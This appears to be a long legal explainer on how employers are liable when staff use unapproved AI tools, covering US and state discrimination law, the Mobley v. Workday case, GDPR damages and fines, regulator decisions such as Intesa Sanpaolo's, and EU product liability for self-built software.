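The result depends heavily on the number of applicants. If the manager had been filling a single vacancy and had chosen 6 of 20 younger applicants and 3 of 20 older ones, the ratio would still be 0.5, but the gap would be only 1.1 standard errors, which could easily arise by chance. A disparate-impact claim over an unauthorized tool that one manager uses for one small team may therefore fail, even if the tool is just as biased as one used across the company.

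A company with a significant gap can still win under the ADEA if it proves that the practice rested on a reasonable factor other than age. A 2012 regulation of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these statutes, lists relevant considerations, including whether the employer trained managers to apply the factor fairly, limited their subjective discretion and assessed the effect on older workers. The logistics company cannot have assessed the effect on older workers of an agent it did not know about.

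Courts also disagree on whether the ADEA allows outside applicants to claim disparate impact. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh Circuit, which includes Illinois, and the Eleventh Circuit, which includes Florida, have held that it does not. A California federal judge held the opposite on March 6, 2026, according to HR Dive (2026). On the same evidence, the 57-year-old might have a federal disparate-impact claim in San Francisco but not in Chicago.

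### A refusal to hire and the harassment defense

Title VII and the ADEA forbid employers from refusing to hire someone for a prohibited reason, and both define "employer" to include the employer's agents. A company can refuse an applicant only through a person or process acting with its authority. In *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* (1998), the US Supreme Court described hiring, firing and similar decisions as official acts of the company, which supervisors could carry out only with the power the company had given them. The logistics company gave the manager the power to reject applicants, so the rejection binds it regardless of what anyone else knew.

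*Ellerth* and *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton*, which the Court decided on the same day, are better known for a defense that applies when a supervisor creates a hostile working environment but takes no "tangible employment action", such as a dismissal or demotion. The employer escapes liability if it proves that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure or other protections. Boca Raton could not use the defense against Beth Faragher, a lifeguard, because it had never distributed its harassment policy to the beach staff.

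Suppose the manager has a second agent write weekly feedback to the team, and it repeatedly tells a 58-year-old employee to make way for younger people. If this amounts to harassment, the company could rely on the defense if it had a working complaint procedure that the employee unreasonably ignored. The defense no longer applies if the manager demotes the employee because of the agent's assessments. It is also unavailable against the rejected applicant's claim, because a refusal to hire is a tangible employment action.

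Careful employers can still owe less in damages. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), the Supreme Court held that an employer's good-faith efforts to comply with Title VII can protect it from punitive damages for a manager's discriminatory decision. Under the ADEA, a court can double lost pay only if the violation was willful, meaning that the employer knew its conduct was unlawful or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

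### *Mobley v. Workday* and the tool on a personal account

The leading American lawsuit about AI in hiring, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, is against a software vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that employers using Workday's screening tools rejected all of his more than 100 applications, including one he sent at 12:55 a.m., which was rejected within an hour. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed because federal law forbids discrimination by "any agent" of an employer. Workday could be such an agent if its customers had delegated to it the employer's traditional function of rejecting candidates.

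Judge Lin was concerned about a gap in liability. She described a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employers don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. The judge observed that nobody would be liable without a claim against the vendor.

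The court has not decided whether the software is biased. In May 2025 the judge let people who had allegedly suffered age discrimination provisionally join the case as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running summary of the case, reports that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling on applicants' age claims.

On November 10, Workday asked the judge to break up the group and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those who joined, and that the records disclosed in the case contain no data on age. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.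 A hearing on both requests is due on March 9, 2027.

The agency theory is harder to apply when the manager uses a tool through a personal account. Workday's customers were employers, but here the AI provider's customer is the manager, so the provider can argue that the logistics company delegated nothing to it. The applicant can reply that the manager had authority to shortlist candidates on the company's behalf and passed that task to the provider's software.

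What the provider sells probably matters more. In a passage quoted by JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024), Judge Lin explained that a spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40. Workday was different because its tools allegedly recommended and rejected candidates. A general-purpose AI model also evaluates résumés when a manager asks it to, but its provider has not offered to run anyone's hiring and may not know the model is being used this way. A court would have to extend the theory considerably to treat that provider as an employer's agent. A service that sells résumé ranking to individual managers is much more like Workday.

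The theory would let the applicant sue the vendor without releasing the company from liability. The vendor's liability may not depend on the company's. In June 2026, Judge Lin held that under California law an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

### Federal retreat and state rules

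Private lawsuits matter more now because federal agencies have withdrawn from disparate-impact cases. On April 23, 2025, President Trump directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order did not change the statutes, and HRMorning's *AI Hiring Discrimination* notes that employers still face private claims. But an applicant who has received only a form letter cannot demand an employer's records before a lawsuit, as the EEOC can. Without an agency investigation, few applicants would learn that the manager's agent existed.

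California has moved the other way. Since October 1, 2025, regulations under its Fair Employment and Housing Act have expressly covered automated systems that make employment decisions or help people make them. Whether an employer tested for bias is relevant to a claim or defense, as are the quality and recency of the tests and the employer's response to the results. Testing therefore helps an employer but does not guarantee a defense. The Act also makes it a separate violation to fail to take all reasonable steps to prevent discrimination, so a California employer whose manager discriminated may also be liable for failing to check for discrimination.

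An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment, hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. It also requires them to notify employees that they use AI for such purposes. The focus on effects may help older applicants in Illinois, where the federal appeals court does not allow applicants to bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. An employer cannot give notice of a tool it does not know about, and the amendment makes no exception for this. The employer's best argument is that the manager, not the company, "used" the AI, but that argument is weak if the manager was filling the company's vacancies.

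Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The ban adds little in the manager's case, because the logistics company's excuse would be that it did not know what the manager was doing.

### What an employer gains by checking

The statutes agree that ignorance alone does not excuse a discriminatory refusal to hire, but they reward precautions very differently.

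| Law | What checking for such tools can achieve |
|---|---|
| Equality Act, Great Britain | A complete defense, if the employer took all reasonable steps |
| ADEA, United States | Help in proving a reasonable factor other than age, and a lower risk of doubled lost pay |
| Title VII, United States | Protection from punitive damages, but no defense to a refusal to hire |
| California's employment act | Favorable evidence, and an answer to the separate claim of failing to prevent discrimination |
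| Illinois's AI amendment | No stated defense, but a chance to stop the tool or give notice |

Employers may fear that checking a tool for bias will produce evidence against them. The *Mobley* case offers some reassurance, because in June 2026 Workday won a ruling that attorney-client privilege protected its bias-testing data. But an employer generally cannot rely on favorable tests while keeping them secret, so one that wants credit for them in California may have to disclose them.

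### When nobody kept records

Federal rules require most employers to keep applications and other hiring records for one year. California requires four years and covers data from automated systems. These rules work well when the personnel department runs the tool, but here the manager's prompts and the agent's scores are on a personal account, and the manager or the provider may have deleted them. Federal rules mainly require employers to preserve the records they make, so they do not require the company to log the agent's reasoning. California's rule is wider, but the company cannot hand over scores that have been deleted.

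Missing records can hurt either side. In Britain, once the applicant proves facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. A company that cannot explain why the agent preferred younger people will then lose. American employers facing a claim of intentional discrimination must likewise give a lawful reason for the rejection once the applicant has established a basic case.

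In an ADEA disparate-impact claim, the gap in the records hurts the applicant, who must identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. The company's recruitment system may still hold all 400 applications, and an expert can use the graduation dates to estimate ages and recalculate the selection rates. The expert could then show that older people did worse, but the applicant would still need the manager's testimony or a trace of the agent on a company computer to prove that an AI had screened anyone.

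## Data protection law

The GDPR governs the use of personal data in the European Union, including limits on how employers can monitor their staff, and the United Kingdom kept a near-copy of it after leaving. Anyone who suffers damage because an organization broke its rules can sue. The neighbor whose medical details appeared on the claims handler's web page can therefore sue the insurer without having a contract with it or proving that anyone was careless.

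Most of the duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. Processing covers almost any use, including looking up a single record. If a controller breaks the rules, Article 82 makes it compensate the people it harmed, and Article 83 separately allows a data protection authority to fine it. In a damages claim, the controller must prove that it was not responsible, whereas the authority must establish that the controller was at fault before fining it.

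### Why the employer is the controller

The insurer in the claims example decided the purpose of the processing, even though it had never heard of the agent. It collects customers' records to assess claims, and the handler's agent used them for that. The handler chose only the software, and someone working for a controller can make that kind of choice without becoming a controller. Under guidelines from the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, even an outside company that processes data for a client may choose suitable technical means, as long as it does not pursue purposes of its own. Employees are closer to the organization than any contractor, and Article 29 treats them as people acting under the controller's authority, who may use personal data only on its instructions.

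In case C-683/21, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023), considered an app that a public body never formally approved. In March 2020, Lithuania's health minister told the director of the National Public Health Centre to obtain software for tracking people exposed to COVID-19. Someone claiming to represent the center emailed an IT company to say that the center had selected it, and other employees of the center discussed the app's questions with the company. The app operated from April 4 to May 26, and 3,802 people gave it details such as their identity numbers, locations and addresses. The center never signed a contract, acquired the app or authorized its release. The Lithuanian data protection authority fined the center €12,000 and the company €3,000. The center argued that the company was the only controller.

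The Court held that the center could be a controller even without a contract or an authorization. A body is a controller if it actually influenced the purposes and means of the processing for its own ends, even if it gave no written instructions. The app served the center's own task of managing the pandemic, and the center had helped to choose the app's questions. The center would escape responsibility for the public app only if it had expressly objected before the release. It did not ask the company to stop mentioning it in the app until May 15, almost six weeks after the app appeared.

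The same reasoning would cover a manager who informally asks an outside developer to build an AI tool and never tells the procurement department. European Law Blog (2024) applies the ruling to AI tools in this way. The Court accepted that a controller is not liable if the contractor pursued its own purposes, departed from the agreed arrangements, or acted in a way to which the controller could not reasonably have consented. But informal projects usually have no documented arrangements, and the privacy professionals' association IAPP points out that a controller with unclear or undocumented arrangements may struggle to show that a contractor departed from them.

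An employer has a weak argument that its written ban on unapproved AI was an express objection when an employee broke the ban. The Court was describing an outside company. Under Article 28, a processor (a company that handles data for a controller) becomes a controller itself if it takes over the decisions. The GDPR has no equivalent article for employees who choose a forbidden tool to do their work, and it requires the employer to make sure that they follow its instructions.

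As the controller, the insurer is responsible for several breaches. It must have a written contract with any company that processes data on its behalf, and the handler's personal account with an AI provider does not meet this requirement. The refused policyholders can rely on Article 22, which restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Where an exception allows such decisions, the controller must normally still let the person request a human review. The agent was deciding alone once the handler stopped reading the letters, and the insurer could not have offered a review of a process it did not know about.

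### Damages: instructions to staff are not enough

The main ruling on disobedient employees is the CJEU's *GP v juris GmbH* (2024). In November 2018, a self-employed lawyer who was a client of juris, a German legal database company, told it to stop using his data for marketing, apart from newsletters. The company sent two advertising leaflets addressed to him by name in January 2019, and another in May after he had complained. He claimed the cost of a bailiff and a notary, and compensation for losing control over his data. The company replied that it had a system for handling objections, that an employee had not followed instructions, and that taking the objections into account would have been excessively burdensome.

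A court in Saarbrücken asked the CJEU whether an employee's mistake could free the company from liability. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a controller involved in unlawful processing is liable for the damage unless it proves that it is not "in any way responsible" for the event that caused it. The CJEU had already interpreted these rules as a fault-based system in which courts presume the controller's involvement and the controller bears the burden of proof.

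It then considered the employee's position. Employees may use personal data only on the controller's instructions, and Article 32 requires the controller to take steps to ensure that they do. The controller must therefore make sure that its staff apply its instructions correctly. It cannot treat an employee's disobedience as an outside event, because it has a duty to prevent that disobedience.

The CJEU interpreted the exemption strictly. To avoid liability for a breach by someone acting under its authority, the controller must prove that no breach of its own obligations under Articles 5, 24 and 32 caused the damage. Showing that an employee ignored its instructions is not enough. Otherwise, the CJEU reasoned, the right to compensation would lose much of its effect.

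An employer with good controls seems able to meet this test by proving either that it did everything those articles required or that whatever it neglected made no difference. It is uncertain how much the first would help, because Article 5 contains the basic principles of data protection, including lawfulness, accuracy and security, and the handler's agent broke several of them. If a court counts those breaches as the insurer's own, the insurer can never show that they were harmless, however good its supervision was, and its liability would be strict in practice.

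That reading is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's description of the system as fault-based. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), which followed a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the CJEU held that a leak does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its security was adequate. National courts are therefore likely to examine the employer's precautions. The insurer in the example would lose on either reading because it did not check its own logs.

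The claimant still has to prove a breach of the GDPR, actual damage, and a causal link between them. Even a brief loss of control over data can be enough damage if the claimant proves that it happened. But in *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), where a shop handed one customer's documents to another and soon got them back, the CJEU held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not damage if the other customer never learned what the documents contained. As in an American federal court, the neighbor will probably recover nothing if nobody opened the handler's web page.

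National law determines the amount of damages, and courts may award only compensation. In *GP v juris*, the CJEU held that judges may not use the criteria for fines, so neither the seriousness of the breach nor the number of breaches raises the award. Germany's BGH suggested in 2024 that about €100 would be appropriate for a mere loss of control over personal data, in a case about data that strangers had collected from Facebook. At that rate, 2,000 people named on the handler's page would be entitled to €200,000 in total if they all sued.

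### Fines: management need not have known

Fines can be much larger. The maximum for violating the duties on security and breach notification is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For violating the basic principles or people's rights, it is €20 million or 4%. An authority can therefore threaten a higher fine if it treats the agent's unlawful use of data as the insurer's own conduct than if it charges the insurer only with weak security.

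The CJEU settled the main conditions in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), decided on the same day as the Lithuanian case. Deutsche Wohnen was a property company with about 163,000 homes. In 2017, the Berlin authority found that the company's group kept tenants' identity, tax and health insurance records in a system that did not ensure their deletion. In 2019, it fined the company about €14.4 million for failing to make regular deletion possible. A Berlin court threw out the fine because it read German law as allowing an authority to fine a company only for an offense by one of its representatives or a member of its governing bodies.

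The CJEU rejected the German rule that an authority must identify a guilty individual before it can fine a company. The GDPR places its duties on controllers, including companies, and none of its provisions sets that condition. Companies are liable for breaches by their directors and managers and by "any other person acting in the course of the business" on their behalf. National laws may not add a further condition, because it would weaken the fines and make enforcement differ between member states. Under the German rule, an authority would often have been unable to fine a company for an AI system that a junior employee had built.

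The CJEU also sided with the company on fault, holding that an authority can impose a fine only if it establishes that the breach was intentional or negligent. Several governments had argued that states could allow fines without fault, but the court noted that the GDPR lists the intentional or negligent character of the breach among the factors for a fine and does not mention liability without wrongdoing. A controller is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it realized that it was breaching the GDPR.

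The CJEU added that a company can be fined even if its management neither took part in the breach nor knew of it. It took this rule from competition law, where the European Commission fines companies for price-fixing by their sales staff. If directors' ignorance were a defense, a company could reduce its risk of a fine by keeping them uninformed.

The competition cases depend on whether the employee was authorized to do the job, since no company authorizes its staff to fix prices. On that view, the handler's carelessness can count as the insurer's even if the insurer never authorized anyone to build an agent. In practice, data protection authorities more often fine an employer for its own weak controls, which avoids the question of authorization.

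| | Damages, Article 82 | Fines, Article 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove fault | The controller must disprove it | The authority must prove intent or negligence |
| Damage to a person | Required, however slight | Not required, but can raise the fine |
| The employee broke the rules | No defense by itself | No defense by itself, though good precautions can lower the fine |
| Management did not know | No defense | No defense |
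| What determines the amount | The person's loss, under national rules | Seriousness, fault, precautions, cooperation and similar factors |

### Employee excess

The employer stops being the controller when an employee uses the data for private ends. Lawyers call this employee excess. On March 2, 2021, a German police officer used his work computer for private ends to look up a colleague who was in custody. In February 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Stuttgart upheld a fine of €1,500 against him personally. According to Reed Smith, the court held that he was a controller because he had not only disobeyed instructions but was no longer acting for the police. The court relied on the EDPB's guidelines. Heuking's *Higher Regional Court of Stuttgart* (2025) mentions a fine of €3,500 on another officer, who had searched the population register.

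In a decision about Swedish Customs, by contrast, the employer remained responsible. Officers in its law enforcement branch had linked their private Google Photos accounts to their work phones, which then automatically copied photos and videos from their official duties to Google. Customs pointed out that it did not permit the service, but Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, replied that the ban did not remove Customs' responsibility as controller. The officers had taken the pictures for work, so only the choice of storage was unauthorized. The same reasoning applies to a claims handler who uses an unauthorized AI tool to clear a backlog.

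In 2019 Germany's data protection authorities agreed that employee excess means conduct that, on a reasonable view, is not part of the employer's business. According to BRANDI's *Informationen zum Datenschutz* (2025), the test is whether the act objectively falls within the employee's tasks, regardless of selfish motives. Unlike the majority, the Bavarian authorities do not regard an employee who merely looks up records for private reasons as a controller, because the employer still decides how the database works. In their view, the employee becomes a controller only by processing the data further with resources that do not belong to the employer.

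The handler who copies records to train a program for sale would be a controller under all of these approaches. The vengeful handler is harder to classify. Refusing claims is objectively part of the job, so the insurer might remain the controller for the malicious refusals under the German authorities' test. The Stuttgart court's emphasis on private purposes suggests instead that the handler would be the controller. Publishing the accident files out of spite would make the handler a controller under either approach, much as Skelton became a controller of the payroll data he leaked in the Morrisons case.

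An employer can still be liable when an employee exceeds their authority. BRANDI notes that giving the employee access to the data can be enough to involve the employer in the processing, and the employer must then prove that it was not responsible. Proper access rights, training and checks help it do so if it has documented them. An employer that approved of the conduct is responsible for it. The data protection authority can also act against the employer for poor security. A database of decisions on Hugging Face records that in February 2026 the Belgian authority warned the finance ministry about security after an employee looked up a woman's address and visited her at home.

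### Decisions on tools that staff used without approval

The clearest example of a fine over an unapproved AI tool dates from 2021. News reports revealed that Swedish police were using Clearview AI, an application that compares a photograph of a face with billions of images from the internet. IMY, Sweden's data protection authority, opened an investigation, and the police said that a few employees had used the application without authorization. IMY fined the police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) under the Criminal Data Act, which applies to law enforcement in place of the GDPR and imposes similar duties.

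IMY's main findings concerned the police as an organization. The police had not taken sufficient measures to ensure, and be able to demonstrate, that their processing was lawful. They had also processed facial recognition data unlawfully without first assessing the risks. An IMY legal adviser said the police were responsible for making sure that employees knew the rules. IMY ordered further training and told the police to inform the people affected where secrecy rules allowed and to have Clearview's copies erased as far as possible.

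IMY fined Swedish Customs only 300,000 kronor for the Google Photos breach. It faulted the agency's routines and technical barriers, and said the agency should have restricted which applications staff could install. IMY set the fine considerably lower than it otherwise would have because only a few employees were involved, the uploaded files had been deleted, and the agency had since tightened its guidelines and limited downloads. The fine is only roughly comparable to the police fine, since the police had used facial recognition on people without their knowledge.

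The most detailed decision about a chatbot comes from the information commissioner of the Australian state of Victoria (OVIC). According to its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), the worker used ChatGPT to draft a Children's Court report about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offenses. The child's father had reportedly used a doll for sexual purposes, but the draft presented the doll as evidence that the parents provided "age-appropriate toys". The error made the risk to the child look smaller, although it did not change the court's decision. The worker had also given OpenAI names and sensitive details about the family.

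The worker's department itself reported the incident in December 2023. It then found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 cases from the worker's wider unit over one year. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the department's staff, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023.

The department argued that it already had a policy on acceptable use of technology and training on privacy, security and human rights. OVIC found these far from sufficient, because general guidance could not teach staff how to use a new kind of tool. The department had no rules on generative AI and no technical controls on access to it. OVIC accepted that guidance issued after the incident was broadly suitable, but the department still knew almost nothing about what staff were doing with these tools.

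Victorian law required only reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure, so a department with better controls might have avoided a finding. OVIC did not fine the department but issued a compliance notice that required it to ban child protection staff from using such tools, block a list of them, and scan regularly for new ones to add. The blocking and scanning had to continue until November 5, 2026. OVIC reported that the department accepted the findings.

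The newest decision concerns the energy supplier Energa-Obrót and is reported in *Use of unauthorised data processing tools led to a personal data breach* (2026), published on June 22 by Poland's data protection authority, UODO. During the pandemic, door-to-door sales staff of the company's business partners exchanged work messages on WhatsApp, which Energa-Obrót had not authorized. The company learned of this by chance, when a former salesman asked for help recovering unpaid wages from his old employer. His private phone contained scans and photographs of customers' contracts.

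The company investigated, concluded that a breach affecting at least 15 people had occurred, and notified the authority the same day. UODO still found that the company had not taken adequate security measures or properly checked its partners' safeguards. It reprimanded the company and the partners. The only fine, 10,145 złoty, went to the partner that had allowed its staff to use WhatsApp. This partner had also tried to play down its role and shift the blame.

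No authority appears to have published a later fine over an employee's unapproved use of a chatbot or AI agent. European authorities do regard the employer as potentially responsible. CPO Magazine reports that the Dutch authority issued guidance in August 2024 that employers may be responsible for personal data that staff enter into chatbots as part of their work. The authority had received several breach reports about chatbots, including one about a worker at a medical practice who had entered patients' details against the practice's rules.

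### The undetected insider at Intesa Sanpaolo

The largest fine in this group concerned an employee who used no AI and no outside tool. According to PPC Land (2026), the employee, who worked at a branch of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo in Barletta, viewed the records of 3,573 customers without a professional reason between February 2022 and April 2024. These customers included politicians, celebrities, the bank's own managers and about 2,450 people connected with his life and work. ISTOÉ's *Ex-bancário Intesa Sanpaolo acessa dados de autoridades* (2026) reported in September that he would stand trial for accessing accounts, including those of Italy's president and prime minister.

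The employee's conduct was a plain case of employee excess, yet Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the bank €31.8 million in March 2026. It accepted the bank's choice to let staff search the entire customer base but found that the bank had not matched this access with adequate controls. The bank's alerts relied mainly on the number of searches within a set period. The employee made 6,637 searches over 460 working days, or about 14 a day, which may not look unusual for a bank worker. The Garante said that the bank should have checked whether a search made sense for that employee and should have required a supervisor's approval for customers outside his portfolio.

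An alert based on a simple count of files read would have caught the handler's agent, but it could miss an agent that read only 14 files a day. To catch the slower agent, an insurer would need the kind of contextual check that the Garante described. That check must respect the limits on monitoring staff.

The bank made matters worse by responding slowly and underreporting the breach. Its systems first flagged the employee in October 2023, but his searches continued for another six months. According to an order the Garante (2024) issued in November 2024, the bank said its privacy team had reviewed his queries that February. By May 21, 2024, an internal audit had counted 3,572 affected customers. In July the bank notified the Garante of a breach involving nine customers and marked the notification as complete. The Garante learned the real scale from the press in October.

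The bank had also lowered its estimate of the risk and decided not to tell customers individually, doing so only when the Garante ordered it to. According to the German blog datenschutz notizen, the bank based its estimate on the culprit being an insider, whereas the authority expected it to consider the possible effects on customers. The Garante treated the late and incomplete notification as a separate breach and as a reason for a higher fine. Other aggravating factors were the long duration, the number of people affected and three earlier decisions against the bank. In the bank's favor, the Garante considered its cooperation during the proceedings and its new controls, although the bank had introduced these only after the breach. Italian law allowed the bank to settle by paying half the fine within the appeal period.

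### How authorities treat early detection and self-reporting

| Body | How the authority learned the facts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish police | News reports | Fine of about €250,000 |
| Swedish Customs | Not given in IMY's summary | Fine of 300,000 kronor, reduced for prompt correction and limited use |
| Victorian department | The department's own report | Compliance notice, no fine |
| Energa-Obrót | The company's own report | Reprimand, no fine |
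| Intesa Sanpaolo | An incomplete report, then the press | Fine of €31.8 million |

No organization avoided a finding of inadequate controls by reporting. The two that reported fully and promptly were not fined, but five cases are too few to show that this was the reason. OVIC was considering only whether to issue a compliance notice. The Polish breach was small, and UODO did not say that it had spared Energa-Obrót a fine because of the report.

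Article 83 provides better support for lenient treatment. Authorities must consider what the controller did to reduce the damage, how far it cooperated, and whether and to what extent it notified them. However, the EDPB's 2023 guidelines on calculating fines treat a notification that the GDPR requires as neutral. A controller generally has to report a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, so promptly reporting the handler's public web page would only fulfill that duty. An organization that volunteers a problem it had no duty to report can expect more credit.

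Detecting a breach early helps an organization more than reporting it does, because early detection shortens the breach and reduces the number of people affected, both of which lower the fine, and gives the organization time to correct the problem. In case C-768/21 (CJEU, 2024), an employee of a German savings bank had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without authorization. The bank disciplined the employee, obtained a written assurance that the data had gone no further, and notified the data protection authority, which took no action. The customer wanted the authority to fine the bank. The CJEU held that authorities need not impose a fine or another measure if it is not necessary to remedy the breach, for instance where a controller with suitable safeguards acted as soon as it learned of the problem and kept it from happening again.

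Intesa Sanpaolo received the first alert and, months later, had an accurate count, but did not act on either in time. Detecting a breach without responding can leave an organization worse off, because the alert shows when it could have stopped the breach.

Reporting itself does not reduce the damages an organization owes, since the court considers only the person's loss. Finding the system early can reduce them by limiting that loss. If the insurer had taken down the handler's web page on the first evening, before any stranger opened it, the neighbor would probably have had no damage to claim for.

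## Strict liability for defective products and dangerous activities

Data protection law compensates people for what happens to their records, but it does much less for someone physically injured by an unauthorized AI system, who may turn to product liability instead. Car companies expect such claims, but a hospital whose nurse wrote a program on the ward will argue that it is not liable because it does not make software.

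Suppose a nurse at a private hospital uses an AI coding tool to build a calculator that reads a patient's chart and suggests a dose of blood thinner. The nurse tests it on 50 old charts, finds no mistakes, and shares it with two colleagues but not with management. Months later the calculator misreads a decimal point in a patient's weight, and the overdose causes serious bleeding. If a court finds that the nurse and the colleagues took reasonable care, an English or American patient cannot hold the hospital vicariously liable. Strict product liability would remove the need to prove anyone's fault.

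### When the employer is the maker

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and lists software as a product, which lawyers had disputed under the old rules. The directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) say that software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud (European Union, *Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024). Information is not a product, so the rules cover a program that calculates a wrong dose but not an e-book that contains one.

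A manufacturer is any person or company that develops a product, has someone else develop it, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name on it. The definition expressly includes those who develop a product for their own use, so a hospital that does this with a program is a manufacturer even if it has never sold one. According to the notes to the German government's bill, published by the Bundestag (Germany's parliament), the ordinary definition obviously covers such makers already, so the German text does not mention them separately.

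The directive does not settle whether the employee or the employer is the manufacturer when an employee builds a product unasked. On a literal reading, the nurse could be the calculator's manufacturer, having developed it. But that reading would also make every software engineer the manufacturer of an employer's programs, so courts will normally have to treat what staff build for their work as the employer's product. No court has yet had to decide whether this changes when the employer did not approve the work. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, a case about data protection fines, the CJEU held that a company is responsible for the conduct of anyone acting in the course of its business, whether or not management knew. A court that applied the same principle to product liability would treat the hospital as the manufacturer, because the nurse built the calculator for the hospital's patients. It would probably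 not do so for an app that the nurse wrote at home to sell.

If the nurse put the hospital's logo on the calculator, the hospital could object that it never allowed this. That objection is weak when an employee uses the logo at work, because a patient has no reason to doubt it, although it would be a good one if a stranger had stolen the logo. The hospital's position is even weaker if a ward manager asked for the calculator, because whoever has a product developed is its manufacturer.

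An employer can also become a manufacturer when its staff alter a product it bought. Under Article 8, whoever substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control and then puts it into service counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. If a technician connects an unapproved agent to an infusion pump so that the agent changes the flow rate by itself, the hospital may be liable for a defect in the pump unless it proves that the defect was in a part the technician did not change. The pump's original maker has not consented to the connection merely by making it technically possible.

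The AI company whose model reads the charts may also be liable, as the maker of a component, unless it proves that the nurse's design caused the defect. Neither the company's involvement nor a disclaimer on the calculator's opening screen reduces what the hospital owes the patient. The hospital must pay the patient and can then try to recover a share from the company.

### Who can claim, and for what

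Only individuals can claim, although their heirs, their insurers and consumer groups may sue in their place. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. An injured patient can recover lost earnings and, where national law allows, compensation for pain. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that the directive removes the old €500 deductible for property damage.

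Pure financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves under this directive, so it does not cover most of the harm that office AI causes. The neighbor whose medical details appeared on the claims handler's web page could not recover under it, nor could the rejected 57-year-old job applicant or the policyholder who lost only the savings spent on repairs.

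The policyholder whose home deteriorated after the refusal has a more interesting claim, because water damage to a home is property damage, but the agent may not count as "defective". A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, which the recitals distinguish from fitness for use. An agent that misreads insurance policies is unfit for its job, but few people would call it unsafe, and the water came from a pipe. A court could still find that refusing urgent repairs can foreseeably ruin a house, but the contract claim against the insurer is much simpler.

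The most likely small claim is for deleted data. If an employee of a photo storage service lets an AI agent clean up the servers and the agent erases customers' family pictures, the customers can claim the cost of restoring them, but they have no material loss if the service has a backup.

### Proving a defect when nobody kept records

The patient has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. The hospital gains little by claiming that nobody predicted the AI's behavior. Under the European Union's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.

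The directive also helps claimants with evidence, as the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have done in fault-based claims. Once the patient presents enough to make the claim plausible, the court must order the hospital to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, which can include documents that the hospital has to compile for the purpose. If the hospital fails to disclose, the court presumes that the calculator was defective.

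An unauthorized tool raises an awkward question here. The nurse's instructions to the coding tool and the record of each calculation may exist only in the nurse's personal account. The patient will argue that an employer can tell its employee to hand over work records, so they are at its disposal. The hospital will reply that it cannot open a private account. If the court accepts the hospital's answer, the patient has other presumptions to use:

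- The court presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, including rules that require it to log its own operation.
- It presumes a defect if the injury came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it presumes a defect, a causal link or both once the patient shows that they are likely.

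Compliance with safety rules may decide the case. EU law generally treats software that calculates doses for individual patients as a medical device, and a hospital that makes devices for its own use must document their design. A nurse who builds such software alone will rarely have documented it. The hospital may rebut the presumption of defect, but the test results it would want are those an approval process would have produced.

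The hospital's own ignorance is irrelevant to its remaining defenses. A manufacturer escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, and a misread decimal point is easy to discover. The manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product entered service. That defense fails if the defect came from software still under the manufacturer's control, including updates it allowed someone else to supply. If the calculator went wrong only after the AI company replaced its model, the patient can argue that the hospital had allowed such changes by relying on the company's service.

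### "We never put it into service"

Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. This looks like the natural defense for an employer that never approved a tool. A product is placed on the market when it is first supplied to others in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. It is put into service when it is first used in the course of a commercial activity without having been supplied before. The recitals give lifts, machinery and medical devices as examples of products that can be put into service this way.

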